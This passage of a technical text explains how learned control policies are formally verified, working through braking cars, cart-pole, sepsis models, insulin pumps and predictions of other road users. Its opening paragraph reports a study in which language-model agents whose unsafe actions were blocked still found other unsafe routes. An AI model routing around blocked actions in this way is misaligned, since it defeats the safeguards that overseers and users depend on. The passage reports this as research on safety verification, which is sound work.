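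Blocking known hazards can also push a system towards others. In a study reported by Dantas and colleagues, researchers blocked 94% of the unsafe actions of language-model agents carrying out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than one task in 20 both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. A fixed decision tree cannot look for another route, but retraining can have a similar effect. The retrained AI Clinician recommended low doses of vasopressors more often than the original. This may help patients whose low blood pressure would otherwise go untreated. But unnecessary vasopressors were among the six hazards that Jia and colleagues identified, and none of the four sepsis rules forbids a low dose for a patient who does not need one.

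## Checking behaviour over time

The fourth of the seven assumptions is that the proof covers behaviour over time. A proof of φ does not, because each decision changes the speed and gap that the next decision depends on.

Suppose the repaired tree, which brakes at gaps of 20, 54 and 110 m in its three speed bands, makes a decision only every 0.5 s. A car is travelling at 20 m/s and the gap is 54.1 m. The tree does not brake, and φ allows this because the car needs only 53.3 m to stop. By the next decision the car has covered another 10 m. The tree now brakes, but the gap is 44.1 m and the car still needs 53.3 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 10.5 m/s (38 km/h), although both decisions satisfied φ.

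Drug doses can go wrong in the same way. A limit of 10 units of insulin per dose does not stop a model from giving 10 units every hour. Injected insulin keeps working for several hours, so the doses add up.

In a closed-loop proof, the policy π reads the state x at each step and chooses an action, and the environment model f gives the next state:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)).

The usual safety claim is that no sequence of states starting in the starting set enters an unsafe set, such as the states in which the car has hit something. For simplicity, the braking example assumes that the car holds its speed until the tree outputs a brake command, and then brakes until it stops.

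### Unrolling the loop

Bounded model checking looks for a failure within a fixed number of steps, k. The verifier gives each step its own copy of the state variables and writes a formula that links each copy to the next through the tree and the equations of motion. It then adds a condition that at least one state is unsafe and uses a solver to search for values that satisfy the formula. Any such values describe a complete sequence of events ending in failure. If the solver proves that there are none, the system is safe for k steps.

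This does not cover later steps. Suppose the car starts 200 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. The tree first brakes after 7.5 s, when the gap is 50 m, and the car hits the obstacle 10.8 s after the start. A check that covers only the first ten decisions, or 5 s, misses the collision.

Longer horizons take more computation because every step adds another copy of the tree. Over ten steps, a tree with six leaves allows up to 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) sequences of leaves. Solvers can rule out most of these sequences in bulk, but not always enough of them, as Chang and colleagues found when they put all the steps of CartPole into one formula.

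### Invariants and barrier functions

To cover unlimited time, a proof can use an invariant, which is a set of states with three properties:

- it contains every starting state;
- it contains no unsafe state;
- from any state in the set, the next state is also in the set.

By induction, a system that starts in the set never leaves it and so never becomes unsafe.

In the braking example, a natural candidate is the set of states in which the car still has room to stop, d ≥ D(v). With the repaired tree, the third property fails because the car can go from a gap of 54.1 m to one of 44.1 m in one step. Raising the thresholds to 24, 64 and 120 m fixes this. If the tree brakes, the car has room to stop and does so. If it does not brake, the gap is above the threshold T, so half a second later it is above T − 0.5v. The thresholds must therefore satisfy T − 0.5v ≥ D(v), which only needs to be checked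 at the top speed of each band.

| Speed band | New threshold T | T − 0.5v at top speed | D(v) at top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 m/s | 24 m | 19 m | 18.3 m |
| above 10, to 20 m/s | 64 m | 54 m | 53.3 m |
| above 20, to 30 m/s | 120 m | 105 m | 105 m |

These three calculations prove that a car starting with room to stop never hits the obstacle, however long it drives. The RSS proof about following distances uses the same type of induction.

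A barrier function B expresses an invariant as a formula. It is at most zero in every starting state, positive in every unsafe state, and cannot rise from zero or below to a positive value. Here B(v, d) = D(v) − d works. In continuous time, a verifier can check that B is falling wherever it equals zero, so it cannot cross into positive values.

Checking an invariant is often much easier than finding one. For example, "the car has not hit anything" is true in every safe state but is not an invariant, because a car driving at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 5 m away satisfies it and is about to crash.

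### VIPER and the first proofs about tree policies

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, which replaces a neural policy with a decision tree trained to imitate it. Simple imitation treats every disagreement with the network as equally bad, but whether a car brakes for a moment matters far more 54 m from an obstacle than on an empty road.

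VIPER measures this with the network's action values. Q(s, a) is the total future reward for taking action a in state s and following the network afterwards, and V(s) is the reward for following the network throughout. The weight of a state is the cost of the worst possible action there:

ℓ(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a) over all actions a.

Training then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the network, and later it is the latest tree, so the data include situations that the tree's own mistakes lead to.
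2. Label each state with the network's action and add it to the data.
3. Draw a sample in which states appear in proportion to ℓ(s).
4. Train a new tree on the sample.

At the end, VIPER keeps the best-performing tree. On the Atari game Pong, its tree needed 769 nodes to play perfectly, whereas the tree from an imitation method that did not use the action values needed 7,967.

Bastani and colleagues then proved properties of three trees.

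| Task | Tree size | What the proof covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs | 769 nodes | Small input changes do not alter the move, at five chosen states | under 2.9 s per state |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 nodes | The paddle never misses the ball | under 5 s |
| Cart-pole | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for 10 steps | 1.5 s |

The Atari proof covers only single decisions. Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the game, so they could not prove anything about how play develops over time.

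They did have equations for the toy game, in which a wall replaces the opponent. They proved that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always comes back up. The ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step on a screen 20 units high, so a round trip takes at most 40 steps. Checking 40 steps was therefore enough to cover a game of any length.

The tree had scored perfectly in 50 test games, but the first attempt at a proof failed because the solver found that the paddle could oscillate and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. Bastani and colleagues found that either of two repairs let the proof succeed. One added a test at the top of the tree that selected a safer move. The other made the paddle slightly longer, which changed the game instead of the policy. Similarly, a carmaker could fit better brakes instead of changing the driving policy.

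The cart-pole proof is much weaker. It covers only ten steps, or 0.2 s at the usual rate of 50 decisions a second, and it uses a linear approximation of the equations. Bastani and colleagues proved that a different cart-pole tree is stable, meaning that the system settles at the upright position from anywhere in a small region around it. They used a Lyapunov function, which is related to the barrier function and must keep decreasing until the system reaches its target. The proof took 3.9 s. A tree trained without regard to stability also kept the pole up in every test, but it was not stable.

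### Following sets of states

Reachability analysis calculates every state the system could be in after each step. The tree's thresholds split the set of starting states into pieces, one for each leaf those states reach. Every state in a piece leads to the same action, so the verifier can apply the equations of motion to the whole piece at once. It then repeats the process on the resulting sets.

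Suppose the analysis starts with all cars travelling at 20 m/s with gaps from 60 to 80 m. The repaired tree brakes only at gaps of 54 m or less, so no car brakes at the first decision, and by the next one the gaps run from 50 to 70 m. Only cars with gaps up to 54 m now brake, and those with gaps below 53.3 m no longer have room to stop, so the analysis has found the failure.

With more complicated equations, the pieces have awkward shapes, so the verifier encloses each one in a simpler shape such as a box. This keeps the method sound but adds states that the system can never reach. These extra states accumulate, so an "unsafe" result may be a false alarm.

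Earlier methods for verifying tree policies checked the system only at the instants when the tree makes a decision, so they could miss a drone leaving its permitted corridor and returning between decisions. In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (2023), Schilling, Lukina and colleagues use polynomials with an error margin to enclose all the states the system passes through during each interval. Their algorithm also checks whether the newest sets of states lie entirely inside earlier ones. If they do, no new states can appear, and the algorithm has found an invariant without anyone having to suggest one.

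| System | State variables | Tree size | What the proof covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor drone | 6 | 177 nodes | It follows a corridor to the end, over 30 decisions | 84 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 5 nodes | The pole stays close to upright forever | 15 s |
| Acrobot, a two-link swinging arm | 4 | 7 or 9 nodes | The free end reaches a target height | 101 or 113 s |
| Mountain car | 2 | 9 nodes | The car reaches the top within 132 steps | 7 s |

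These times are averages over ten runs on a laptop. Elsewhere the paper gives longer times for some of the same systems, including 6.5 minutes for the drone and 40 s for cart-pole. For a neural network controlling the same drone, an earlier tool had to split the starting set into 16 parts and took between 10 and 59 minutes on each.

The cart-pole result covers unlimited time, but its specification limits only the angle of the pole, so the cart could still run off the end of a real track. Schilling and colleagues could not verify a version in which the pole starts hanging down and has to swing up. In their experience, the size of the tree matters less than how often the set of states straddles one of the tree's thresholds, because the set splits each time it does.

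König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, show that a policy that passes a short check will not necessarily pass a longer one. They checked six cart-pole policies with almost perfect scores, three trained with VIPER and three trained directly as trees. Here the cart also had to stay within its allowed area. All six policies passed for ten steps, but none passed for the full 200, and the proof for one stopped after 27.

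Some of these verdicts may reflect the verifier's limits, but König and colleagues found real failures in two of the trees. One tree failed from 12 of 100 million random starting states. A test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure in that tree.

Their system, VESPA, also tries to repair the trees. It traces each failure back to states from which the policy might still recover, then retrains the tree partly from those states. On cart-pole, the average number of verified steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, which is still less than two seconds of balancing. Most runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory. Retraining without the counterexamples reached at least 85.2 steps, so extra training may explain most of the gain, though the memory limit makes this hard to judge. The repaired policies balanced for less time in ordinary tests, where the mean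 score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

VESPA did better on mountain car, which has only two state variables. None of the 12 original policies was safe. In 53 of 60 runs, VESPA produced a policy that provably reached the goal within 200 steps from every standard starting position, compared with 46 of 60 without the counterexamples. Schilling and colleagues' mountain-car proof covered about 30% of those positions.

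### How hard the general problem is

Checking one decision of a single tree takes at most one calculation per leaf. Schilling and colleagues prove that when the tree acts repeatedly over unlimited time, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. This holds even with the simplest dynamics, in which the tree's output is just added to the state.

The proof uses a decision tree to simulate a computer. The state consists of three numbers: two counters and a program's current line number. The tree's tests find the current line and check whether a counter is zero. The leaf then raises or lowers a counter by one and moves to another line. Machines with two counters can run any computer program. A verifier that could always determine whether such a system would reach a given state could therefore determine whether any program stops, but Alan Turing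 proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

With a finite horizon, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete. It can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but every known method can take exponential time. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, such as deciding whether a rule list's prediction can change.

These results rule out a fast verifier that works for every tree, but they do not show that a particular braking policy is hard to verify. The hard cases include trees built to simulate a computer, and no carmaker would deploy such a tree. Schilling and colleagues verified their own examples in minutes.

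### Grouping states by predicates

Predicate abstraction checks groups of states instead of following the system step by step. The verifier starts with a few yes-or-no statements about the state, called predicates, such as "the car has room to stop", and groups together all states with the same answers. For each pair of groups, a solver determines whether the policy can take the system from some state in the first to some state in the second. The results form a finite map. If the map contains no route from a starting group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe for any number of steps.

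The map may show a route that the real system cannot follow. If the only predicate is "the car has hit the obstacle", a car 200 m away and a car 5 m away belong to the same group, so the map shows a direct route from the start to a crash. The verifier checks whether a real car could follow that route. If not, it adds a predicate that separates the two cars, such as "the car has room to stop", and draws the map again.

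In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024), Jain, Cascioli and colleagues apply this method to tree ensembles, using Veritas to answer the questions about pairs of groups. One of their benchmarks is a simplified logistics problem from Airbus. Aircraft parts arrive by transport plane and wait in racks until the factory requests them in an unpredictable order. A state is unsafe if every rack is full. In another benchmark, they check whether Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot that senses the distance to obstacles, ever drives into a wall that starts K steps ahead.

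For a safe neural policy on Turtlebot, verification time did not grow with K because the method found a small proof of safety that did not depend on the distance to the wall. Bounded model checking would have needed another copy of the policy for every extra step.

The ensembles usually performed about as well as the networks they imitated, although good policies for the Airbus problem were sometimes hard to learn. They were often orders of magnitude faster to verify, and some took seconds when the corresponding network reached the 12-hour limit. Kohler and colleagues' objection applies here too, since the trees and the networks needed different solvers. A general-purpose verifier, nuXmv, beat the new method on some benchmarks but failed completely on Turtlebot.

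Tree ensembles derived from one unsafe robot network were safe. In the last step before the wall, the ensembles turned, whereas the network kept driving. Jain and colleagues describe this as a coincidence, since nothing in the training encouraged it.

### Trees and networks that drive

Interpretable Continuous Control Trees apply more directly to driving. Each leaf contains a short linear formula for a continuous action such as steering or acceleration. Paleja, Niu and colleagues tested them in four driving simulations in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*. On a multi-lane ring road, a tree with 16 leaves and three inputs per formula earned an average reward of 1,281, compared with 1,012 for the largest neural network. On a figure-eight track, the network scored slightly higher than the best tree, 1,104 to 1,089. The trees had at most a few hundred parameters,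 while the networks had more than 70,000.

These figures are averages rather than proofs, and König and colleagues' results show that crashes can occur even when the average is near-perfect. Paleja and colleagues support their claim that the trees are verifiable by citing other researchers' work on checking the robustness of tree-based models in linear time. But robustness is a property of single decisions, so it does not establish that a car avoids collisions over a whole drive.

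Related papers use the trees in more realistic settings. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, demonstrated them with 14 physical robot cars. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) adds two simulations based on realistic lane layouts. It suggests that experts could still verify trees that are too large for ordinary users to interpret. This is plausible for single decisions, but a closed-loop proof would also need a model of the other cars.

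An annual competition for closed-loop verifiers does include such a model, though its controllers are neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which had four tools and 12 benchmarks. In the cruise-control benchmark, a car follows another at about 30 m/s with an initial gap of 79 to 100 m. The car in front suddenly slows down, and for the next 5 s the follower has to stay at least 10 m behind it, plus the distance the follower travels in 1.4 s. One of the tools, CORA, took 3.2 s to prove that it does.

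The scenario is fairly gentle. The car in front receives a braking command of 2 m/s², a quarter of the 8 m/s² in the RSS example. After 5 s it is still travelling at about 23 m/s, so the proof ends while both cars are moving.

CORA ran 23 tests across the benchmarks. It verified 14, found violations in seven and left two undecided. One of the 14 was a cart-pole system, which CORA verified only after the researchers shrank each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, leaving 2.6% of the original set by volume. In another benchmark, where a robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, CORA took 412 s for a network with standard training and 2.3 s for one trained to cope with uncertain inputs. How a policy is trained can therefore matter as much for verification as the choice of verifier.

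### From benchmarks to a road junction

The last row of this table is an illustrative driving scene.

| System | State variables | Horizon | Source of the dynamics | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong, Bastani and colleagues | 5 | unlimited | exact rules of the game | none |
| Cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues | 4 | 10 steps | linear approximation of known equations | none |
| Cart-pole, Schilling and colleagues | 4 | unlimited | known equations | none |
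| Cart-pole, König and colleagues | 4 | at least 92.7 steps on average | known equations | none |
| Mountain car, König and colleagues | 2 | 200 steps | known equations | none |
| Drone, Schilling and colleagues | 6 | 30 decisions | simplified equations | none |
| Turtlebot, Jain and colleagues | several, including distances to obstacles | unlimited | a model that allows more outcomes than can really occur | none |
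| Cruise control, Sasaki and colleagues | 6 | 5 s | simplified equations | one car with a fixed braking command |
| Drone, Sasaki and colleagues | 12 | 5 s | known equations | none |
| Town junction with 20 road users | at least 80 | a whole trip | no exact equations for people's behaviour | 19, reacting to the car and to each other |

The 80 variables cover only each road user's position in two directions, speed and heading. If a verifier split the range of each variable just once, it would have to follow 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, boxes, which is too many for even faster computers to handle.

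A good invariant might prevent the work of checking from growing exponentially. RSS, for example, handles cars in pairs, so the work grows only with the number of cars. But someone has to find a similar invariant for junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, and then show that a learned policy respects it.

### What AI-written proofs change

In 2026, AI systems proved several long-standing mathematical conjectures, and proof-checking software such as Lean confirmed the proofs. The same abilities should help with invariants, which can take insight to find but are often easy to check. An AI system could propose thousands of candidates and pass each to a verifier. A bad guess would waste computing time but could not produce a false proof, as long as the verifier is sound.

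This could make some closed-loop proofs require much less computation. König and colleagues' verifier runs out of memory because it follows every piece of the reachable set for up to 200 steps. With an invariant, it would need to check only one step from each state in the invariant. AI systems could also help design the policy and its invariant together, much as raising the braking thresholds made "the car has room to stop" an invariant.

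Schilling and colleagues' theorems also apply to AI provers, so no system, however capable, can settle every case over unlimited time. Some finite cases may still take too long to check in practice. Even checking a proposed invariant can be hard if the equations are complicated and have many variables. No invariant can prove an unsafe policy safe, and at least two of the six near-perfect cart-pole policies were unsafe.

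A proof checker also confirms only the theorem as written. If the theorem lets the tree make decisions continuously when the real car makes one every 0.5 s, the checker will accept a valid proof that doesn't apply to the real car. Engineers would still have to read the theorem's statement line by line, including the decision interval, the starting set and the equations of motion, even if nobody reads the proof.

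## The mathematical model of the patient or the traffic

The fifth of the seven assumptions is that the environment model covers real-world conditions. All the braking proofs so far assume a car that slows at a steady 6 m/s². If a wet road reduces this to 4 m/s², the stopping distance in metres rises from v + v²/12 to v + v²/8.

| Speed band | Repaired tree brakes at | Dry stopping distance at top speed | Wet stopping distance at top speed |
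|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 m/s | 20 m | 18.3 m | 22.5 m |
| above 10, to 20 m/s | 54 m | 53.3 m | 70 m |
| above 20, to 30 m/s | 110 m | 105 m | 142.5 m |

Every band now fails. A car travelling at 20 m/s that starts braking 54 m from the obstacle hits it at about 11 m/s (41 km/h). The higher thresholds of 24, 64 and 120 m, which passed the closed-loop check, are also too low. Both proofs are correct, but they assume a dry road.

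### Exact, probabilistic and over-approximating models

An exact model gives a single next state for each state and action, as the dry-road equations do. Most of the closed-loop benchmarks use exact models. These models are easy to calculate with, but no real car or patient follows them perfectly.

A probabilistic model assigns a probability to each possible next state. Suppose one approach in 20 takes place on a wet road with braking at 4 m/s², and the rest on a dry road with braking at 6 m/s². With thresholds of 24, 64 and 120 m, a car approaching at 20 m/s stops in time on the dry road but crashes on the wet one, so the verifier would calculate a 5% chance of a crash. If a third of approaches are actually wet, the true chance is 33%, but the calculation would not reveal the mistake.

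An over-approximating model gives a set of possible next states, with no probabilities. The set should include everything the real system can do, and it usually includes more. For example, the deceleration might take any value from 4 to 8 m/s² and change from moment to moment. A car that always slows by at least 4 m/s² stops no later than one that slows by exactly 4, so checking the wet stopping distances is enough. Adding the distance the car covers in the half second between decisions gives safe thresholds of 27.5, 80 and 157.5 m.

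Because of this caution, no tree with these inputs can satisfy both the requirement to stop in time and the formula ψ against early braking. At 30 m/s, ψ rules out braking at any gap above 145 m. A car at 150 m must therefore not brake, but half a second later it will be at 135 m and unable to stop in time if the road is wet. A third input for wet roads would resolve the conflict, but the proof would then depend on that input being correct.

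Over-approximating models can also be too narrow. If ice reduces braking to 1 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 220 m to stop.

### Testing a model against measurements

Measurements can help in choosing the range of 4 to 8 m/s². A model is reachset-conformant to a real system if, at every time step, the set of outputs the model allows contains every output the real system can produce. A proof that the model never reaches an unsafe output then also applies to the real system.

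Lützow, Urbano and colleagues build such models for a car's brake system in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). They start with an ordinary model and add uncertain quantities, such as a disturbance at each step. They then look for the smallest ranges for these quantities that still put every recorded run inside the model's predictions. The ranges need to be small because a model that allows every behavior is useless, even though it is conformant.

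Suppose engineers record 100 stops, and the decelerations range from 5.5 to 6.8 m/s². At 5.5 m/s², a car needs 56.4 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the tree's 54 m threshold is too short even on a dry road.

On the brake test bench, a single model covered all operating conditions and hardware variants. When engineers change a part, they can widen the ranges immediately and narrow them after new measurements. Lützow and colleagues also prove that conformant models of separate parts combine into a conformant model of the whole system, whether the parts act in sequence, side by side or in a feedback loop. A system with five parts, each available in three versions, has 3⁵ = 243 configurations, but engineers would need to analyse only the 15 part versions.

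*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) acknowledges that researchers can check conformance for the samples they have but cannot prove it in general. If the 100 recorded stops and the next one all take place under the same conditions, each of the 101 is equally likely to be the weakest, so the chance that the next stop is weaker than all the recorded ones is 1 in 101. Reducing that chance to one in a million by this argument would take about a million recorded stops. If all the recorded stops were on dry roads, the argument gives no bound for stops on wet roads.

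The type of conformance also has to suit the specification. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a pendulum that a disturbance moves to one of two positions, a or −a, and that is still there at the next step. A model in which the pendulum always swings from one position to the other allows the same two positions at each step, so it is reachset-conformant. Verification with this model can correctly prove that the pendulum never goes beyond a, but it would also "prove" that the pendulum changes sides, which never happens.

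Rules about the order of events, such as the school-bus rule, therefore need a stricter relation called trace conformance, in which the model can reproduce every complete sequence of outputs. Simulation conformance is stricter still, because the model must also match the system's internal states, which researchers then have to measure too. The method finds suitable ranges for all three relations and limits the probability that new behaviour falls outside the model. Researchers tried it on two simulated systems and on data from an industrial robot, on which tests are much easier to repeat than on a patient.

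### A verified policy for treating sepsis

The AI Clinician's designers modelled sepsis treatment as a Markov decision process, a probabilistic model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Other researchers later turned this approach into a standard benchmark called ICU-Sepsis. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Dennis Gross, 2026) analyses the benchmark with a tool that combines a verifier for probabilistic models with methods for explaining policies.

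The benchmark has 717 states and is based on about 17,000 patient records. It groups similar patient conditions into clusters and describes each cluster by the average of 47 features, such as age, blood pressure and recent treatment. One extra state represents admission to intensive care. The probability of moving from it to a given condition is the share of patients who arrived in that condition. The 25 actions combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressor. Patients count as survivors if they were alive after 90 days.

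Gross illustrates the method with a much smaller model. In state 0, action A leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to state 1 with probability 0.7. Action B leads to death with probability 0.6 and to state 1 with probability 0.4. From state 1, the patient survives with probability 0.8. The chance of survival is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 with action A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 with action B. For the full benchmark, the verifier solves one such equation per state:

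p(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′),

where p(s) is the highest possible chance of survival from state s and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′.

| Quantity in the model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Survival under the best possible policy | 0.8751 |
| Survival under the worst possible policy | 0.633 |
| Lowest possible chance of severe organ failure at some point | 0.4428 |
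| Lowest possible chance of low blood pressure at some point | 0.5274 |
| Survival under the trained policy | 0.8751 |

"Severe" and "low" refer to the worst quarter of values, and the figures include patients who arrive in that condition.

Gross first trained the policy to copy the optimal policy that the verifier had found. During further training, a safety layer replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The trained policy matches the optimal one, but given this training, the match shows only that the copying worked.

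The policy is also a neural network, with four layers of 512 neurons, so nobody can read it. The verifier can still check it, because it only has to look up the network's action in each state. It could check a decision tree in the same way. But this covers the network only at the cluster averages, and a real patient's measurements will almost never equal one of those exactly. Gross preferred a network to a table of optimal actions partly because a network might generalise to new patients, but its recommendations between the averages remain unverified.

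Gross then tested which inputs the policy used. He removed each input and recalculated the chance of survival. Separately, he shuffled each input's values to see how often the policy's actions changed. The total fluid given in the previous four hours mattered most in both analyses, and it ranked first in 93.4% of states. He suspects that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose while making little use of information about the patient's condition.

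Relying on the previous dose could be dangerous on a ward, where that dose might have been a mistake. More innocently, the network may have used it mainly to tell patient conditions apart, since it saw only a few hundred distinct ones. Either way, the perfect score did not reveal the problem. A doctor reading a small decision tree would have noticed a first test on the previous fluid dose straight away.

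### Why 0.8751 is not a patient's chance of survival

The figure of 0.8751 is exact for the benchmark, but there are several reasons why it could be wrong for patients.

Clustering discards information. Patients in the same cluster can differ in ways that affect how they respond to a drug, but the model makes the same predictions for all of them. The model also ignores how a patient reached the current state, unless one of the 47 features records it.

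The records date from 2001 to 2012, and sepsis care has changed since then, so even a model that described those patients perfectly could be inaccurate for today's patients.

The transition probabilities are estimates. The 716 conditions and 25 actions make 17,900 combinations, more than the number of patients. Each patient contributes several decisions, but some combinations will almost certainly be rare. If a treatment gives patients an 80% chance of survival and five patients receive it, there is a 33% chance that all five survive and the treatment looks perfect. A search for the best policy favours treatments whose results were good by chance, so the calculated optimum is likely to be too high.

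A cautious analyst could replace each estimate with a range. In the small example, if the chance of survival from state 1 is between 0.7 and 0.9, the chance under action A is between 0.79 and 0.93. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a related method called safe policy improvement, which accepts a new policy only if it is better in every model that fits the data. The method needs a lot of data and does not yet scale to large problems.

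Confounding is harder to fix. Doctors choose treatments partly based on things the records don't capture, so patients who receive a drug differ from those who don't. Suppose a cluster contains 100 patients. Doctors give vasopressors to the 50 who look sicker, and 30 of them survive. The other 50 get none, and 45 survive. A model built from these records gives a 60% chance of survival with the drug and 90% without it, so the model's optimal policy withholds the drug.

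Suppose the drug actually helped, and only 25 of the sicker patients would have survived without it. The model's optimal policy would then save 70 of the 100 patients, fewer than the 75 the doctors saved and the 90 the verifier calculated. Ten times as many records would make the wrong figures more precise but would not correct them. The real data may well contain effects like this, since Festor and colleagues found that patients whose low blood pressure went untreated tended to be less sick in other respects.

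Conformance tests on the same records would not expose this error, because the model correctly predicts what happened to the patients doctors chose to treat. Finding out what happens under a different policy requires a randomised trial or very strong assumptions about how doctors made their choices. Gross repeats the designers' warning against using the benchmark to guide medical practice. The benchmark is useful for finding faults in policies and comparing methods.

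### Insulin pumps and the physiology of glucose

Type 1 diabetes is easier to model because researchers understand much of how insulin works. An artificial pancreas measures a patient's glucose and adjusts an insulin pump automatically. Many controllers for it use the Bergman model, which has two central equations:

dG/dt = −p₁(G − G_b) − X·G + M(t),

dX/dt = −p₂X + p₃(I − I_b).

G is blood glucose, I is insulin in the blood, and G_b and I_b are their resting levels. X is the strength of insulin's effect, which builds up and fades with a delay, and M(t) is glucose from meals. The positive constants p₁, p₂ and p₃ differ between patients. A third equation describes how insulin from the pump enters and leaves the blood.

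These equations protect against one form of confounding. People usually take insulin when they eat, so glucose often rises after a dose, and a model fitted only to records might learn that insulin raises glucose. The Bergman model cannot learn this because its X·G term has a minus sign.

*The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* (2023) describes mathematical models as the most common and established way to evaluate new insulin dosing strategies. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted one simulator, UVA/Padova, as a substitute for animal testing when developing glucose controllers. This shows regulatory trust in a patient model, though replacing animal tests requires less trust than replacing trials in people.

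The model's constants still vary. Suppose one unit of insulin usually lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL. Two units take it from 180 to 100, which is safe. If exercise raises the effect to 60 mg/dL per unit, the same dose takes glucose from 180 to 60, below the usual safe limit of 70.

*Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) presents a controller that provably keeps glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL in the Bergman model if three conditions hold. The paper also reports a 72-hour simulation with ten meals. But the controller appears to have been designed by hand, which makes it easier to analyse than a learned one.

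Proofs about learned components are more limited. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) reports formal checks on a very small neural network that predicts glucose and was trained on data from a version of the accepted simulator with 30 virtual patients. Checking a predictor can establish useful properties, such as that more insulin never raises the predicted glucose, but it does not show that a controller using the predictor is safe.

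*Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) pairs a learned insulin controller with a simple backup that turns off the pump. The backup has to take over early because the system cannot counteract insulin the patient has already received. In all 1,000 test runs of a simulation with a linear patient model, the first version of the learned controller reached a state from which even the backup could not prevent low glucose. After retraining, this happened in none of 1,000 runs, which shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Switching to the backup in time gives stronger protection, but the patient model is needed to predict when to switch.

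In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the patient model is itself learned. A safety layer predicts the patient's glucose after each proposed dose and penalises doses that would take it outside a range narrower than 70 to 180 mg/dL, which leaves a margin for prediction errors. The size of this margin is an educated guess unless someone can prove a bound on the errors. If they never exceeded 15 mg/dL, for example, limits of 85 and 165 would be enough, by the same argument as for a surrogate that differs from its network by at most ε.

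### Predicting where other road users could be

The physics of a car is simpler than the physiology of a patient, but no equations describe what other drivers will decide to do. Set-based prediction calculates every position those drivers could occupy, so it doesn't need to predict their decisions.

Suppose a car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². After one second it has covered between 16 and 21 m. After two seconds the range is 24 to 44 m, and after three it is 25 to 69 m. If the automated car avoids the whole range at every moment, it cannot hit the car ahead, whatever that car's driver does within those limits.

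The set of positions a pedestrian could reach soon becomes too large to drive around. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 m from the car's path and could walk in any direction at 2 m/s. The pedestrian could be in front of the car in one second, just as its brakes begin to work. At 10 m/s the car covers 10 m in that second and needs 18.3 m to stop. If it is between 10 and 18.3 m away when the pedestrian steps out, it can neither get past first nor stop in time. At 2 m/s this range shrinks to between 2 and 2.33 m, but only a stationary car is provably safe in this model.

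Developers therefore have to exclude some behaviour, and each way of doing so adds an assumption. They can assume, for example, that people obey the law. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) calculates the space that other cars could occupy and then removes the parts they could reach only by breaking a traffic rule, such as a ban on passing. Deleting only the illegal positions at each moment leaves the space needlessly large, because it still contains legal positions that a car could have reached only through illegal ones. The improved method also removes those. A plan based on the remaining space is safe as long as nobody breaks the rule.

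Another option is to learn from each driver's behaviour. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) estimates the likely actions of surrounding vehicles from their motion alone. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) starts with a general assumption about how sharply human drivers might steer, brake or accelerate, and updates that assumption by observing them. This lets an automated car drive less cautiously. But a driver who has braked gently for ten minutes will brake hard if a child runs into the road, so past behaviour is weak evidence of how someone will drive in an emergency.

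Models trained on large amounts of traffic data have a similar weakness. *Towards Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving* (2024) argues that training a model to find the most likely paths does not ensure that its predictions cover the path a vehicle takes. It proposes measuring both how often the predicted area covers the real path and how large that area is. These measures show the trade-off between coverage and area size, but 99% coverage is far from a guarantee.

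Some road users are hidden behind a parked van or a building. The planner in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) assumes that hidden areas may contain a person or vehicle and calculates where they could emerge. It prevented every collision in three simulated junction scenarios while making reasonable progress. This is encouraging because it shows that a cautious model need not bring traffic to a halt. However, the planner was designed to put safety before comfort and traffic flow, and three scenarios are very few.

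RSS takes the same general approach. If regulators set its limits from data on how people drive, they would still have to decide how rare a behaviour must be before a car may ignore it.

### The argument for guaranteed safe AI

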